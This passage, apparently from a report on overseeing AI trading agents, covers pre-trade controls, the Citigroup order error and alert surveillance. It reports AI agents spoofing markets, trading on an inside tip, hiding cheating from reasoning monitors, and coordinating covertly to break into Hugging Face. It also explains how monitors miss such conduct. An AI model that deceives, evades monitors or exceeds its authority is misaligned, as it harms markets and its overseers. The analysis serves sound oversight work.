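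The loop shows why a cap on single orders is not enough, since each bid is harmless by itself and only a running total reveals the problem. That total has to include orders that have not traded yet. If the limit is 12,000 shares and the agent holds 11,000, with ten bids of 200 waiting in the order book, a program that counts only completed purchases will allow bids for another 1,000 shares, and the agent could end up with 14,000.

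The broker then checks the order against what it knows about the client's credit, and the exchange applies its own limits. In Britain, the FCA Handbook's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to have price collars and caps on the value and volume of an order.

### What American and European rules require

American rules put the duty on the broker. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in 2010 (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). A broker with access to an exchange must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital threshold. The broker must also reject orders outside its price and size limits, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. It has to block trading in securities that a customer may not trade and keep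 unauthorised people off its systems. Its chief executive certifies every year that the controls comply.

The broker must keep financial risk controls under its direct and exclusive control. A customer's AI agent therefore cannot raise its own credit limit, even if its owner tells it to.

European rules put the main duty on the firm that runs the algorithm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires price collars, caps on order value and volume, and a limit on messages. Every order a firm sends must immediately count towards these limits. After a set number of repeated executions, the firm must also switch off a strategy until a designated member of staff re-enables it. A firm may send an order that a limit has blocked only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function has verified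 the request and a designated person has authorised it. Britain kept RTS 6 in its own law after leaving the EU.

Besides blocking orders, the regulation requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, monitor their trading for signs of manipulation, generate alerts within five seconds of an event, and test their emergency arrangements every year. For derivatives, firms must also limit the positions they hold.

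Neither the American nor the European rule gives a number for the largest permitted order. The American text requires "appropriate" thresholds and the European one refers to "uncommonly large" orders, so each firm sets its own limit. But RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their market and credit limits as prices and liquidity change. For example, if half the bids in an order book disappear, a firm must roughly halve its cap on sales to keep their price impact constant.

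FINRA's *Market Access*, a guide by the body that oversees American brokers, lists protecting the stability of the financial system among the American rule's purposes. But a threshold based on one customer's credit does not reflect how many other customers will sell at the same time. The rule can prevent a single broker's failure from spreading, but it cannot prevent the selling spirals described in the previous section, in which every seller can afford its trades.

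Regulators issued further guidance in 2025 and 2026. In August 2025, Britain's FCA published a review of trading firms' controls. The review introduced no new rules, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. According to CMS's *FCA: Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, most of the firms reviewed understood their obligations under RTS 6, but their compliance varied significantly, even allowing for differences in size and complexity.

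In February, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a briefing for national supervisors that covers pre-trade controls, testing and the use of AI. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* reports ESMA's clarification that trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of an order, other than where to route it, even when people intervene. A firm therefore cannot avoid the rules by having an employee click to approve prices that an AI agent has chosen. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* notes that the briefing is not binding and that supervisors need not explain a decision to depart from it.

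Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* draws on a European review of pre-trade controls that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The crash coincided with a typing error at the American bank Citigroup.

### How Citigroup turned $58 million into $444 billion

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London subsidiary wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares. The order-entry system accepted either the basket's value or a number of share-index units. The trader typed the value into the units field, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the FCA fined the firm. By the notice's figures, each unit was worth roughly $7,650, so the system created a $444 billion basket of 349 stocks.

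Citigroup's systems stopped most of it, but in several stages.

| Stage | Amount stopped | Amount left |
|---|---|---|
| The trader enters the basket at 8.56 a.m. | | $444 billion |
| Two hard blocks in the order-entry system | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Checks in the execution system, before trading | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions while the orders were trading | $163 billion | $26 billion |

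Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries by the time the trader cancelled everything at 9.10 a.m., and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside Britain had fallen just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the first sales.

The bank used two kinds of limit: hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and soft blocks, which a trader could dismiss. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reports that the basket set off 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. The system listed them all in a pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling down, which the system allowed.

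Better design of that window might not have been enough, because the trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which gave the total value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. A person who has just dismissed hundreds of alerts may not read another. An LLM agent could read all 711 lines, but it would still treat a soft block as more text to weigh against its instructions. The firm therefore needs a hard block for any order that must never go out.

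The important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket, which Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used since May 2013. London relied partly on a $2 billion cap on the order for each stock in the basket, which was far too high. The intended orders averaged about $166,000 and the mistaken ones about $1.3 billion, so a mistaken order of average size was still under the cap.

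The bank later cut this cap to $250 million, which would have stopped an average order in the mistaken basket. But 349 orders just below the new cap could still add up to $87 billion, so the whole basket needs a cap too. The PRA also found no hard blocks based on an order's price or on its size relative to the share's usual daily trading volume.

Some existing limits had become less useful. When markets became volatile at the start of the Covid pandemic, Citigroup had raised the threshold of a control that suspended live orders, and it had failed to review whether the new level was still effective. It had also tested its systems one at a time. A test that sent a large mistaken basket from order entry to a simulated exchange might have exposed the gap in its controls.

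Luck and the design of the execution program limited the damage. The program spread the sale over the rest of the day, so it had executed less than 1% of the orders it received by the time the trader noticed the mistake. The monitoring staff did not notice in time. One team had handed its duties to another eight minutes before the error, and the replacements escalated none of the 284 alerts they received. A separate team's software filtered out all but eight alerts, and that team sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

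The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

An earlier accident at Citigroup shows that blocking orders can also cause harm. In May 2018, a client asked the bank to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The two trades should have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase into smaller orders and entered 2 million shares in the closing auction, but they did not notice that the sale had been rejected until the auction had ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

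An AI agent that automatically resubmits rejected orders in smaller pieces could make the same mistake much faster. A safer system would treat linked orders as a unit, so that blocking one also holds back the other. The effect of a loss limit also depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. A limit that forbids further orders freezes the agent's holdings, while a stop-loss rule sells them and adds to the fall in prices. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech about AI trading, Hall (2024) warns that similar stop-loss practices at many firms can lead to correlated selling.

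### Limits on average harm can permit disasters

A developer can also train an agent to respect a limit. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety methods, give the standard form, which adds a cost to the usual reward. In simplified notation, the agent should

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

Here R is the total reward and C is the total cost, such as the disturbance an agent causes to prices. E means the average over all possible outcomes, and d is the highest average cost the developer will accept.

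One common training method rewards the agent with R − λ(C − d), where R is the task reward, C is the measured harm, d is the acceptable amount of harm, and λ is the weight given to harm. The training program raises λ while average harm is above d and lowers it when average harm is below d. The developer therefore chooses d and doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance, as an ordinary penalty would require.

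The weakness lies in the averaging. Suppose d is $10,000 of harm a day, and a developer compares three agents (all figures are invented).

| Harm the agent causes | How often | Average per day | Average over the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | Every day | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| $50 million | One day in 10,000 | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| $500 million | One day in a million | $500 | $50,000 |

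The constraint rules out only the agent that does a small amount of harm every day. It permits both agents that occasionally cause a disaster, and the one that can cause the largest disaster has the lowest average harm.

Some of the methods in the survey limit the average cost over the worst cases instead. If the developer allows an average of at most $100,000 over the worst 1% of days, the agent that causes $50 million of harm exceeds the limit. But the agent that causes $500 million stays within it, because its bad day is so rare that it hardly affects even this average.

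Harm that is rare at one firm also becomes more frequent across the market when many firms run the same agent. With about 250 trading days a year, an event that occurs on one trading day in 10,000 happens about once in 40 years. If 200 firms each run an agent that causes $50 million of harm that often, the market will average five such events a year. If the same news triggers all 200 agents, they will instead cause $10 billion of harm on a single day about once in 40 years.

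Developers may never see the event they are trying to limit. If a disaster has a one in 10,000 chance of happening on any day, a simulation of 10,000 independent days has about a 37% chance of containing none. The agent will then appear to carry no risk of disaster. The simulation may also get the probability wrong, since the true probability depends on how real competitors behave.

A hard block applies to every order, including harmful orders that the agent rarely sends. It also stays in place when the agent is retrained, whereas Qi and colleagues warn that updates can erase an agent's safe behaviour while leaving its abilities intact. But the developer has to know in advance which measurable action leads to the disaster. A daily cap on sales would stop the $50 million event if excessive selling caused it, but not if a pattern of small orders caused it by frightening other traders away.

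Training and blocking work best together, because training makes dangerous orders less common and a block stops those that remain. An agent that earns more from larger orders may still learn to place orders just below the block's limit all day, so a firm should set that limit on the assumption that its agent will often reach it.

### Training an agent not to spoof

A constraint needs a way to measure the behaviour it limits, and nobody has a formula for how misleading an order is. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) tried to learn such a measure from examples. He put a hand-written spoofing program into a simulated stock market and trained software to recognise its sequences of orders. He then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement learning agent rewarded only for profit. The agent discovered spoofing by itself, because spoofing was the most profitable strategy available.

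Finally, Byrd connected the recogniser to the agent's training. When the agent's orders looked like spoofing, the system reduced the agent's perceived reward and changed which actions the agent selected. The agent stopped spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one than spoofing would have earned.

This is encouraging because it suggests that developers can discourage misconduct they cannot define, as long as they have examples of it. But the agent learned to avoid only what the recogniser could detect. A recogniser trained on one hand-written spoofer may miss a different kind of decoy, and an agent under pressure to make money will search for those gaps. The recogniser may also penalise honest market makers' strategies, since an honest cancellation can leave the same order log as a spoofer's.

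A developer could reduce the risk of gaming by building a second recogniser from different examples, keeping it out of training and using it only for tests. If the agent passes the recogniser used in training but fails the second, it has probably learned to avoid detection. The developer must not then retrain the agent until it passes both, because that would turn the second recogniser into another training signal.

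### Written instructions to LLM agents

A firm can give an LLM agent a limit in plain English, such as "do not sell more than $1 million of shares a day". Writing the limit takes minutes instead of weeks of training. A written limit can also cover conduct that no formula can describe, but it works only if the model follows it.

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, tested how faithfully LLMs follow trading instructions. He built a simulated stock market with an order book and described each agent's role in a few sentences. For example, he told value investors to buy shares when the price was below their true value and sell when it was above, and he told market makers to place bids slightly below the current price and offers slightly above it. In one set of tests, he varied only the ratio of the share price to the true value, from 0.1 to 3.5. The value investors tended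 to buy when the ratio was below 1 and sell when it was above. Agents told to follow price trends responded less to the ratio and more to recent price movements.

The agents kept to their roles even when this lost them money. Lopez-Lira concludes that LLMs do not naturally maximise profit but follow their instructions. This sounds reassuring, since an agent that does not pursue profit unless instructed to has less reason to break a rule.

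However, his agents faced little conflict. Their instructions described a trading style and did not tell them to stop losing money, so a loss gave them no strong reason to abandon that style. The GPT-4 agent that traded on an inside tip had conflicting instructions, to respect the rule and to improve results, and it usually followed the second. Both findings are compatible with a model that tries to do what people ask. But a model that tries to obey must still choose between conflicting instructions, and a trading firm will nearly always ask for both profit and compliance.

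A firm could measure this for its own agent by keeping the rule fixed, raising the profit from breaking it, adding messages from an impatient manager, and counting the violations at each step. An agent that never breaks the rule in a simulation without such pressure may break it often when its job appears to be at stake. The result would apply only to that model with that wording, so the firm would have to repeat the test whenever it changed either.

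An LLM receives the firm's rules, the news and the contents of web pages all as text, so it may follow commands that an attacker has hidden in a page instead of the firm's instructions. Qi and colleagues recommend keeping trusted instructions strictly separate from retrieved material, giving an agent only the access it needs, and putting spending caps on its tools. A cap enforced by software outside the agent will still apply if a hidden command leads the agent to try to sell everything.

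An agent can also cause harm by following its instructions exactly. An agent told to sell when prices fall will keep selling in a crash, and Lopez-Lira's agents stuck to their strategies as conditions changed. A written strategy therefore needs to include conditions for stopping, and vague wording such as "avoid excessive risk" leaves the agent to decide how much risk is excessive.

In Lopez-Lira's simulator, the agents' instructions prohibited borrowing and short selling (selling shares one does not own). The software also checked every order against the agent's cash and shares before letting it trade, so these rules did not depend on the agents' obedience. Real firms should likewise use software to enforce any limit they can express as a number or a list. Written instructions are a weak limit, but they are better than none for matters of judgement, such as not misleading other traders.

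### Could an agent's goals include market stability?

The limits described so far restrict what an agent does to earn profit for its owner. A more ambitious proposal is to include the public interest among the agent's own goals. Hall argues that each trader aims to maximise returns, whereas the common good is a stable and efficient market. He describes an imaginary agent, "Flo", that profits from predicting other traders' behaviour. Flo might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, which would give it an incentive to make any shock worse. Its behaviour could look normal until a shock arrived.

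In 2022, Anthropic described training a model to judge and revise its own answers against a written "constitution". Hall borrows this idea and suggests that regulators or trading venues could require agents to learn their rule books in the same way. Breeden asks whether agents' objectives could also include public policy goals. She raises this as a question to explore in simulations, in work with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements.

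Following rules against manipulation doesn't guarantee market stability. Such rules would cover much of what Flo might do, but most of the selling in the 2010 flash crash would have complied with them. To restrain that kind of selling, someone would have to specify how much profit an agent should give up for stability.

It is unclear who should do this. Hall doubts that one text could suit every firm and expects firms to adapt the rules to their own models. He also questions whether a mandate is necessary, since the managers of trading firms are already responsible for their algorithms' compliance. Leaving this to firms works for a rule book, which already exists, but it works less well for stability, because a firm that chose its own weight for the public interest would have a strong incentive to choose a small one.

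A regulator could set the weight for everyone, but identical goals might make agents more alike and so more likely to act together. The regulator would also have no international standard to copy. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, consulted in June on twelve voluntary practices, and its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is explicitly not intended to set one.

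Measuring stability is harder still. In the previous section's feedback loop, the nineteenth agent followed the same selling rule as the first but did far more harm. An agent therefore cannot calculate its own contribution to the harm without knowing what all the others will do. The regulator would have to use a substitute measure, such as the amount an agent sells while prices are falling.

Agents could then satisfy the substitute without serving its purpose. If selling after a 2% fall counts against them, they may learn to sell after a 1% fall. Market makers did something similar in 2010, when they met their duty to quote prices by offering to buy shares for a penny. Less selling can also be harmful. If a company really has lost half its value, agents that refuse to sell will keep its share price too high for longer.

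The cost to firms can be worked out from the earlier example of a fund that must decide whether to sell in a falling market. Its expected loss was 1 + 9p percent if it sold and 20p percent if it held, where p was the probability that other funds would sell. Suppose the fund's agent also counts a charge of c percentage points against itself for selling. It will now sell only if

p > (1 + c) ÷ 11

Without the charge, the agent sells once p exceeds 9%. A charge of one percentage point raises that threshold to 18%. Suppose a shock leads every fund to put p at 15%. Without the charge, they all sell and lose 10%, but with it they all hold and lose nothing. If each fund knows that the others have the same charge, p should fall further.

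If only one fund adopts the charge, the others still sell, and it loses 20% by holding when it could have lost 10% by selling. For a $1 billion fund, the difference is $100 million of its clients' money. Few managers could justify this to their clients, many of whom are legally entitled to have the fund run in their interests. A voluntary public goal is therefore unlikely to survive competition, at least where it costs anything, but a requirement on all funds might, because it would protect each fund from the others' selling.

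Even then, a firm would gain by promising to include the charge and quietly training its agent without it. A supervisor would need to test the agents, and their behaviour on ordinary days would reveal little because the charge matters only in a crisis. Hall recommends stress tests that search for hidden incentives to amplify shocks. He also wants evidence that an agent values compliance for its own sake, not just to avoid getting caught. No stress test can yet provide that evidence for an agent that recognises when it is being tested. A cap on daily sales is cruder, but a supervisor can verify it by sending test orders and seeing whether the software blocks them.

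## Detecting harmful behaviour among millions of actions

None of the limits in the previous section stopped the misleading offer. Surveillance, the examination of orders and trades for signs of misconduct, is meant to catch it. It covers many orders together, so it can find patterns that a check on a single order would miss. It also flags far more suspicious activity than people have time to investigate.

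### From an order to an investigation

Suppose the pension fund's agent makes and cancels that offer forty times in a day, each time to buy shares a little more cheaply. The table shows how a typical surveillance process would handle the offers. The deadlines for alerts come from RTS 6, the European Commission regulation on algorithmic trading, and the other delays are rough estimates.

| Step | What happens to the forty offers | Delay |
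|---|---|---|
| Collection | The firm, its broker and the exchange log every order, cancellation and trade | Microseconds for the firm, a day or more for a supervisor |
| Linking | Software matches the offers to one agent and one client | Almost none within a firm, days across firms |
| Scoring | Software compares the sequence with known signs of manipulation | Seconds to hours |
| Alert | A score above the threshold puts the sequence on a reviewer's list | Five seconds for disorderly trading, the next trading day for manipulation |
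| Triage | A reviewer replays the order book, then closes the alert or passes it on | Minutes of work, after hours or days in a queue |
| Escalation | Compliance staff investigate and may report to the exchange or the supervisor | Days or weeks for a report, often years for a case |

RTS 6 requires firms to raise an alert about disorderly trading, such as an algorithm behaving unexpectedly, within five seconds. Alerts about manipulation only have to be ready at the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process involves manual work. A companion regulation sets the same five-second limit for trading venues' real-time alerts. Someone then has to read the alert, and in the five seconds alone Coscia's programs could have completed about seven rounds of their scheme.

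Even a large firm can fail badly at collecting the data it needs to detect harmful behaviour. In March 2024 two American bank regulators fined JPMorgan about $348 million after finding that it had failed to monitor billions of instances of trading activity on at least 30 venues. Supervisors also have to wait for their data. American brokers and exchanges report orders in shares and options to a shared database, the Consolidated Audit Trail, by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. Under the plan that created the database, regulators get a corrected version on the fifth trading day. The rules allow brokers' clocks to be off by up to 50 milliseconds, so if clients of two brokers act within a few milliseconds of each other, the brokers' reports may not show who acted first.

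Monitors need to link orders to their source, because forty such offers from forty unrelated traders would be only weak evidence of harmful behaviour. RTS 6 requires a firm to know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it sends. The FSB suggests that firms also give each AI agent its own identifier.

Scoring turns a sequence of orders into a number. A simple score for spoofing could divide the share of a trader's small orders that are filled by the share of their large orders that are filled. The figures from Coscia's trial were 35.61% and 0.08%, which would give him a score of about 445. Most honest traders would score much lower, but a market maker that quotes large amounts far from the current price and rarely trades them could also score high.

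FINRA, which oversees American brokers, processed an average of 884.9 billion market events a day in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). If they all fell within the main trading session of six and a half hours, that would be nearly 38 million a second. Earlier yearly averages in FINRA's *Key Statistics* range from 315.4 billion to 716.0 billion a day.

In 2025 FINRA referred 1,729 cases of potential fraud, insider trading or other misconduct to other authorities, about one for every 128 billion events. This ratio is not a rate of misconduct, because one case can involve thousands of events and FINRA handles many cases itself. Referrals have not grown with the number of events. FINRA sent 1,781 market abuse referrals in the year with 315.4 billion events a day and 1,369 in the year with 716.0 billion a day. We can't tell from these counts whether most of the extra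 events were harmless or a larger share of the harmful ones went unnoticed.

### Why most alerts are false

When harmful behaviour is rare, even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a surveillance system examines 10 million order sequences in a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector flags 99% of the harmful sequences and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 99 harmful sequences but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so under 1% of the roughly 10,100 flagged sequences are harmful. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, one day's alerts take about 1,680 hours, which would occupy 210 people for an eight-hour shift.

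In general, the share of alerts that are real is

hp ÷ [hp + f(1 − p)]

where p is the share of sequences that are harmful (the base rate), h is the share of harmful sequences that the detector flags, and f is the share of harmless sequences that it flags. When harm is rare, the result depends mainly on how f compares with p. Here f is one in 1,000 and p is one in 100,000, so there are about 100 false alerts for every real one. Raising h to 100% would catch one more harmful sequence and leave the workload almost unchanged. Cutting f by nine-tenths would remove 9,000 alerts.

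People use "false positive rate" both for f and for the share of alerts that turn out to be false. In this example f is 0.1%, while the share of alerts that are false is 99%. A vendor and a reviewer can therefore quote very different false positive rates for the same detector and both be correct.

### What a stricter threshold gains and loses

A firm can reduce false alerts by raising the score required for an alert, but some harmful sequences will then score too low to trigger one. The table continues the example with invented figures.

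| Threshold | Harmful sequences caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 | 10,000 | 1% | 1,683 |
| Low | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 182 |
| High | 70 | 100 | 41% | 28 |
| Very high | 40 | 10 | 80% | 8 |

Lowering the threshold from very high to high catches 30 more harmful sequences and adds 20 hours of review, or 40 minutes per sequence. The next 20 sequences take nearly eight hours each, and the last nine take 167 hours each. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, finding each of those nine costs about $10,000.

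Whether a lower threshold is worth the extra false alarms depends on the harm. A single round of Coscia's scheme earned him far less than $10,000, but a sale that sets off a crash can cost investors billions. One threshold can't suit both, so a firm needs separate detectors, with a lower threshold for the rarer, more destructive harm.

Repetition also makes a harmful agent easier to find. Even with a very high threshold, the detector flags 40% of harmful sequences. If one agent is responsible for all 100 harmful sequences in a day, its account will collect 40 alerts, while the ten false alerts will probably fall on several different accounts. A reviewer who groups alerts by account will find the agent quickly. However, an honest market maker with an unusual strategy may also collect alerts every day, and an agent that does serious damage only once will not stand out.

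### How measured rates compare

Public measurements of detection errors are scarce for market manipulation, but banks' checks for money laundering offer a rough comparison. *Getting to Effectiveness* (Bank Policy Institute, 2018), a survey by an American industry group, covered 19 financial institutions. In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or about 4% of alerts. That lies between the low and very low thresholds in the table. A report is only a suspicion, and a median of 4% of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The figures are old, and banks benefit from showing that their duties are burdensome, but the figures suggest that the invented example is not extreme.

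Security teams have the same problem. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed and interviewed staff who triage cyber security alarms for a peer-reviewed study, *99% False Positives*. The number in the title reflects the staff's impression and is not a measured rate. The staff attributed most false alarms to legitimate behaviour that did match the detector's rule. A market maker's cancelled bid is the same kind of false alarm. Better software may not remove it, because an order log doesn't record intent.

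The share of harmful sequences that a detector catches is harder to measure than the share of its alerts that are false, because someone has to search the unflagged sequences for harm. With the low threshold in the table, ten harmful sequences remain among nearly 10 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to examine about a million to expect to find one. A firm can instead insert known examples of manipulation into the data and count how many the detector flags, but this tests only for harms the firm already knows about.

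### Harm that no single observer can see

RTS 6 requires each firm to monitor the trading that passes through its own systems, including its clients' orders, and to check suspicions against its other activity. The firm cannot check them against trading that happens elsewhere. Suppose software routes the pension fund's misleading offers through one broker and its purchases through another, only because each is cheaper for that type of order. The first broker sees forty cancellations and no profit, and the second sees forty ordinary trades, so neither has much to report.

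FINRA reduces this problem for American shares and options by running surveillance for 26 bodies that operate 35 exchanges. Its surveillance mostly excludes futures, although the 2010 flash crash began in futures and spread to shares.

Combining the data does not help much if no individual agent has done anything wrong. In the earlier feedback loop, every agent followed the same sensible selling rule, so a detector that scores agents one at a time would find nobody to flag. A detector would have to score the market instead, for example by measuring how much more selling each fall in price triggers. With 10 agents in that loop, each round of selling moved the price half as far as the round before, but with 18 agents it moved the price nine-tenths as far. A supervisor who could measure that ratio would see the danger growing before any agent broke a rule. The estimate would be rough in a real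 market, where rounds overlap and other news keeps arriving.

### Detectors that learned from an older market

A detector learns what harmless trading looks like from a particular period and makes more errors when trading changes. Reviewers can then fall behind when they are most needed. Suppose prices become volatile and market makers start cancelling quotes faster. If the share of harmless sequences that the detector flags rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, the low threshold in the table produces about 5,090 alerts a day instead of 1,090, and review takes 848 hours instead of 182.

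The FSB warns that suppliers may replace the models behind their AI systems without adequate notice. If many of a broker's clients use agents built on one supplier's model, trading patterns could change across thousands of accounts overnight. RTS 6 requires firms to review their surveillance systems at least once a year, including how well they limit false alerts and missed cases, but a yearly review is slow when suppliers release new models every few months. Behaviour can also change to evade detection, either because people learn what triggers an alert or because training reinforces whatever the detector fails to flag.

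Sometimes the mismatch between training data and live data exists from the start. The FSB describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, then found that the training data did not represent the data the model would process in use. The model also did not consistently outperform the bank's existing one, and the bank postponed the new model. A surveillance team may find such a mismatch harder to notice because it has few confirmed cases for testing a detector.

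Most machine-learning detectors learn from those confirmed cases, which serve as labels and arrive slowly. Coscia ran his programs in 2011, and the courts were still considering his case in 2017. Some harms have no labels. Simulated agents have learned to inflate a bubble and sell to trend-followers, but there is no confirmed case of AI agents doing so in a real market.

Labels also pass on the mistakes of whoever made them. Developers often treat every sequence that nobody reported as harmless. If the old system missed a form of manipulation, the new system is trained to treat it as harmless.

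Anomaly detection flags unusual behaviour without needing labelled examples, so it can find new kinds of harm. But unusual trading is often harmless, and accounts can keep to their usual pattern even in a crash, as high-frequency traders did in the Flash Crash of 2010.

### Explanations that miss the cause

A reviewer checking an alert wants to know why the agent acted, but an LLM agent's written reasoning may leave out what changed its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more open, but the experiment shows that a model can give a coherent argument for an answer it reached in another way. A trading agent that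 sold because of a rumour could likewise justify the sale with a plausible argument about the company's value.

Systems trained by reinforcement learning usually don't explain their decisions in words, but other software can estimate which inputs influenced a decision. The FSB cautions that these estimates can depend on assumptions and on correlations between inputs. Suppose an agent cancels a large bid while futures are falling and just after its own small sale has gone through. The cancellation looks honest if the software attributes it to the falling futures, but looks like spoofing if the software attributes it to the sale. If the two events usually happen together, the data may not show which explanation is right.

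Qi and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can make people trust an agent more than they should. The danger is greatest when a reviewer has only ten minutes per alert, and so a strong incentive to accept a plausible explanation and close the case. Replaying the agent's decision with only one input changed, such as the futures price, gives better evidence than an explanation. To do this, the firm must have kept the exact version of the agent and every input it received at the time, including any news.

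### AI systems that monitor AI agents

An AI agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error at any of them. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, a task of 300 steps has about a 26% chance of containing an error. The FSB says effective monitoring may sometimes require another AI agent. But if that monitor independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, it will interrupt about 26% of harmless tasks of that length.

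How well a monitor works depends on what it can read. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a more capable model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it learned to keep cheating without writing down its plans. A monitor becomes less useful once its judgements are used to train the model it monitors, as with the spoofing recogniser in the previous section.

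Results on harder tests are less reassuring. In *SHADE-Arena*, Kutasov, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave LLM agents a long task along with a secret harmful one, and asked other LLMs to rate how suspicious each record looked. The best monitor rated a harmful run as more suspicious than a harmless one 87% of the time. In a market with 10 million sequences a day, a monitor this accurate would on average rate about 1.3 million harmless sequences as more suspicious than a harmful one. Stronger models than these 2025 ones may do better, but they would need to be far more accurate.

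Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports more recent measurements of an AI monitor that decides whether Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may take an action without asking the user. A quick first check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%. The complete system let through 17% of 52 real examples in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The rates may differ in trading, but a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.4% of the nearly 30 million daily agent transactions at Robinhood would raise about 120,000 alerts a day.

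Checking in stages also saves money. Suppose an LLM can read one order sequence for half a cent (an invented price). Reading all 10 million would cost $50,000 a day, while reading only the 10,100 alerts from the very low threshold would cost about $50. If the LLM dismissed 95% of the false alerts and kept 90% of the real ones, reviewers would have 589 alerts to check instead of 10,100, and about 15% would be real. They would catch 89 harmful sequences in 98 hours, which is nearly as many as with the low threshold, in about half the time. Sequences that the simple detector missed would never reach the LLM.

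A monitor that is too slow to check an action before it takes effect can only report harm, not prevent it. A monitor that takes two seconds can approve each order from an LLM agent that trades once a minute, but a program that needs 50 microseconds per order could send 40,000 orders in that time. For fast trading, simpler software has to block orders, while an LLM monitor can review conduct afterwards or help staff choose limits.

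A monitor is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent makes a harmful decision 1% of the time and its monitor misses 10% of harmful decisions in general. If their mistakes are unrelated, one decision in 1,000 is both harmful and missed. If the monitor misses 60% of this agent's harmful decisions because they make similar mistakes, that rises to six in 1,000.

Different LLMs are likely to make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of LLMs. On one widely used set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of more accurate models were more closely correlated, even between models from different companies. Buying the monitor from another supplier may therefore help less than a firm expects. This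 is consistent with the earlier finding that LLMs from different companies trade alike.

Giving the monitor different information from the agent may help more. An agent that reads a false news report will sell, and a monitor that reads it too will find the sale reasonable. A monitor that sees only prices, orders and the firm's limits can't be misled by the report, but it also can't recognise when true news justifies a sale. A firm can measure how many mistakes the agent and monitor share by replaying the agent's past mistakes to the monitor, instead of relying on a general test score.

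### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident did not involve trading, but it is one of the best-documented cases of AI agents acting faster than people could review their actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The three investigators worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and had access to OpenAI's records.

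OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but on the evening of 8 July one of them set up an improvised message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over 1,000 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, an average of about nine a minute, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. A person who spent one minute on each message or file would have needed nearly 1,200 hours to review them all.

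A technical report by OpenAI gives the timing of the company's response.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents in an earlier run. Staff trace it to the hacking test and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
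| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has attacked it. |
| 19 July | Another security alert leads OpenAI staff to investigate. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and begins to contain them. |

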